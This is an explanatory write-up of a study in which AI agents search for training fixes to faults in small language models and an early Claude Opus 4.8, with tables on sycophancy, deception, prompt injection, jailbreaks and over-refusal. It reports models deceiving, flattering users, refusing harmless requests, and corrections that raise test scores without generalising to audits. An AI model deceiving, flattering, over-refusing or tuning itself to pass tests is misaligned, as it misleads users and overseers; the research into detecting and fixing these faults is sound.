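Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on SFT and 28% on preference optimisation. Only two used RL, probably because 30 minutes on one GPU is too short for it. 74% of the methods drew on the target model's own replies. In 56%, the agents also filtered the training examples, for instance by keeping a reply only if it satisfied a rule or agreed with the model's other samples. Many of the corrections therefore used a selector, as best-of-n sampling does, but during training instead of at inference.

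The agents' fix for deception, for example, used roughly 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. A prompt might include the statement that the capital of Australia is Sydney and ask the model to continue truthfully. The training reply opens with a short correction, followed by the answer the model gives when asked plainly. A look-alike prompt, of the kind described earlier, is identical except that it names Canberra, and its training reply continues without a correction. Other examples taught the model to keep obeying harmless formatting instructions.

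More training data did not generally help. For seven of the ten faults, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with the score. The typical set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

### Why sycophancy improved least

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search but restricted what the agents could do. The table shows how much headroom the best correction from each search closed, on two of the three tests and overall.

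| Permitted training | Biased feedback | Social sycophancy | Geometric mean of all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data, including the model's own replies | 37.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 61.9% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 67.7% | 33.3% | 26.4% |

The third test, which is closest to the fault in the running example, measures whether a model changes its answer to a question to suit the user. For the unrestricted search, dividing the cube of the geometric mean by the other two results gives 0.264³ / (0.677 × 0.333), or about 8%. Even the best correction barely changed the behaviour that most people would call sycophancy, and most of the improvement was in how the model gave feedback.

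SFT did poorly even when the agents could use any data they liked, and adding a KL term made a large difference. In one version of this term, a frozen copy of the original model reads the question without the user's opinion, while the model in training reads it with the opinion. Training then reduces

KL( π(next token | question with opinion) ‖ π₀(next token | question alone) ).

SFT trains the model on one correct token at each position, whereas this loss also uses the probability the frozen copy assigns to every alternative. The best unrestricted correction also steered the copy's internal activations away from sycophancy before training the model to imitate it.

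Each search ran only once, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% means little. The jump to 18.7% is less likely to be chance. Training on the model's own replies brought no visible benefit here until the loss changed, which qualifies the case for that approach. The restricted searches had no held-out test or audit, so they don't show whether the better losses also generalised better.

### Results outside the original tests

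For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-scoring correction beat the original model on a held-out test. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the training method chosen for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The Petri audits gave a more mixed picture. Corrected models did better on almost every fault and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied. These scores are for three-turn conversations, and lower is safer:

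| | Headroom closed on the agents' tests | Audit score before | Audit score after | Share of the audit gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The two corrections look equally good on the agents' tests, but the one for deception left most of the deception in place in new scenarios. A deception correction from the middle of the agents' ranking scored just as well in the audit, at 5.4, so the last part of the optimisation may have improved only the test scores. However, Chen and colleagues audited only four corrections for each of these faults, and they point out that small models and short training may also limit what is achievable.

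In an extra search on sycophancy, the agents could train only on ideas that a judge rated as novel. The winning correction closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% without this rule after a similar number of attempts. But in the audit, it did worse than the ordinary correction and only slightly better than the original model.

Tuning on a single test was riskier still. One prompt injection correction closed 71% of the headroom on the only test the agents could see and 69% on the held-out test, where the model acts as an agent with tools. On two other tests it closed 2% and −12%, so the model got worse on one of them. A developer who checked only the held-out test would have missed the failure on these two.

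### Safety gains from refusing more

The evasiveness that Ganguli and colleagues saw in best-of-n also appeared in training. In further jailbreak experiments, agents optimised one test of harmful requests at a time, and the researchers rejected any correction that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected corrections closed 80% of the headroom on the HarmBench test and 95% on StrongREJECT, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

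Refusals also limited the results in two larger experiments, in which 12 agents spent a week correcting ten problems at once, using Petri audits as the score. The best accepted correction lowered the average audit score from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. For GLM, over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best-scoring rejected correction closed 65% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, compared with 17% for the best accepted one.

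The refusal limit in these experiments was strict. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing a plainly harmless request, the original GLM model scored 1.01, the accepted version 1.05 and the rejected one 1.87. Some developers might accept a rise to 1.87 in exchange for a much larger reduction in harm. Fixing one problem rarely made another significantly worse, so the main conflict was between safety and helpfulness.

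### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Small open models may be easier or harder to correct than commercial ones. As a first test of this, Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to correct. This version had received some supervised training, including on safety-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual safety training. The agent could write training data but could not change the training method.

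It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

The agent optimised directly for this audit, and 65% is the best of its many scores. Anthropic's training, by contrast, has to cover far more than ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the correction would survive the extensive RL on other tasks that a commercial model goes through. The result is still encouraging for narrow repairs, because it suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to change several specific behaviours of a capable model at once.
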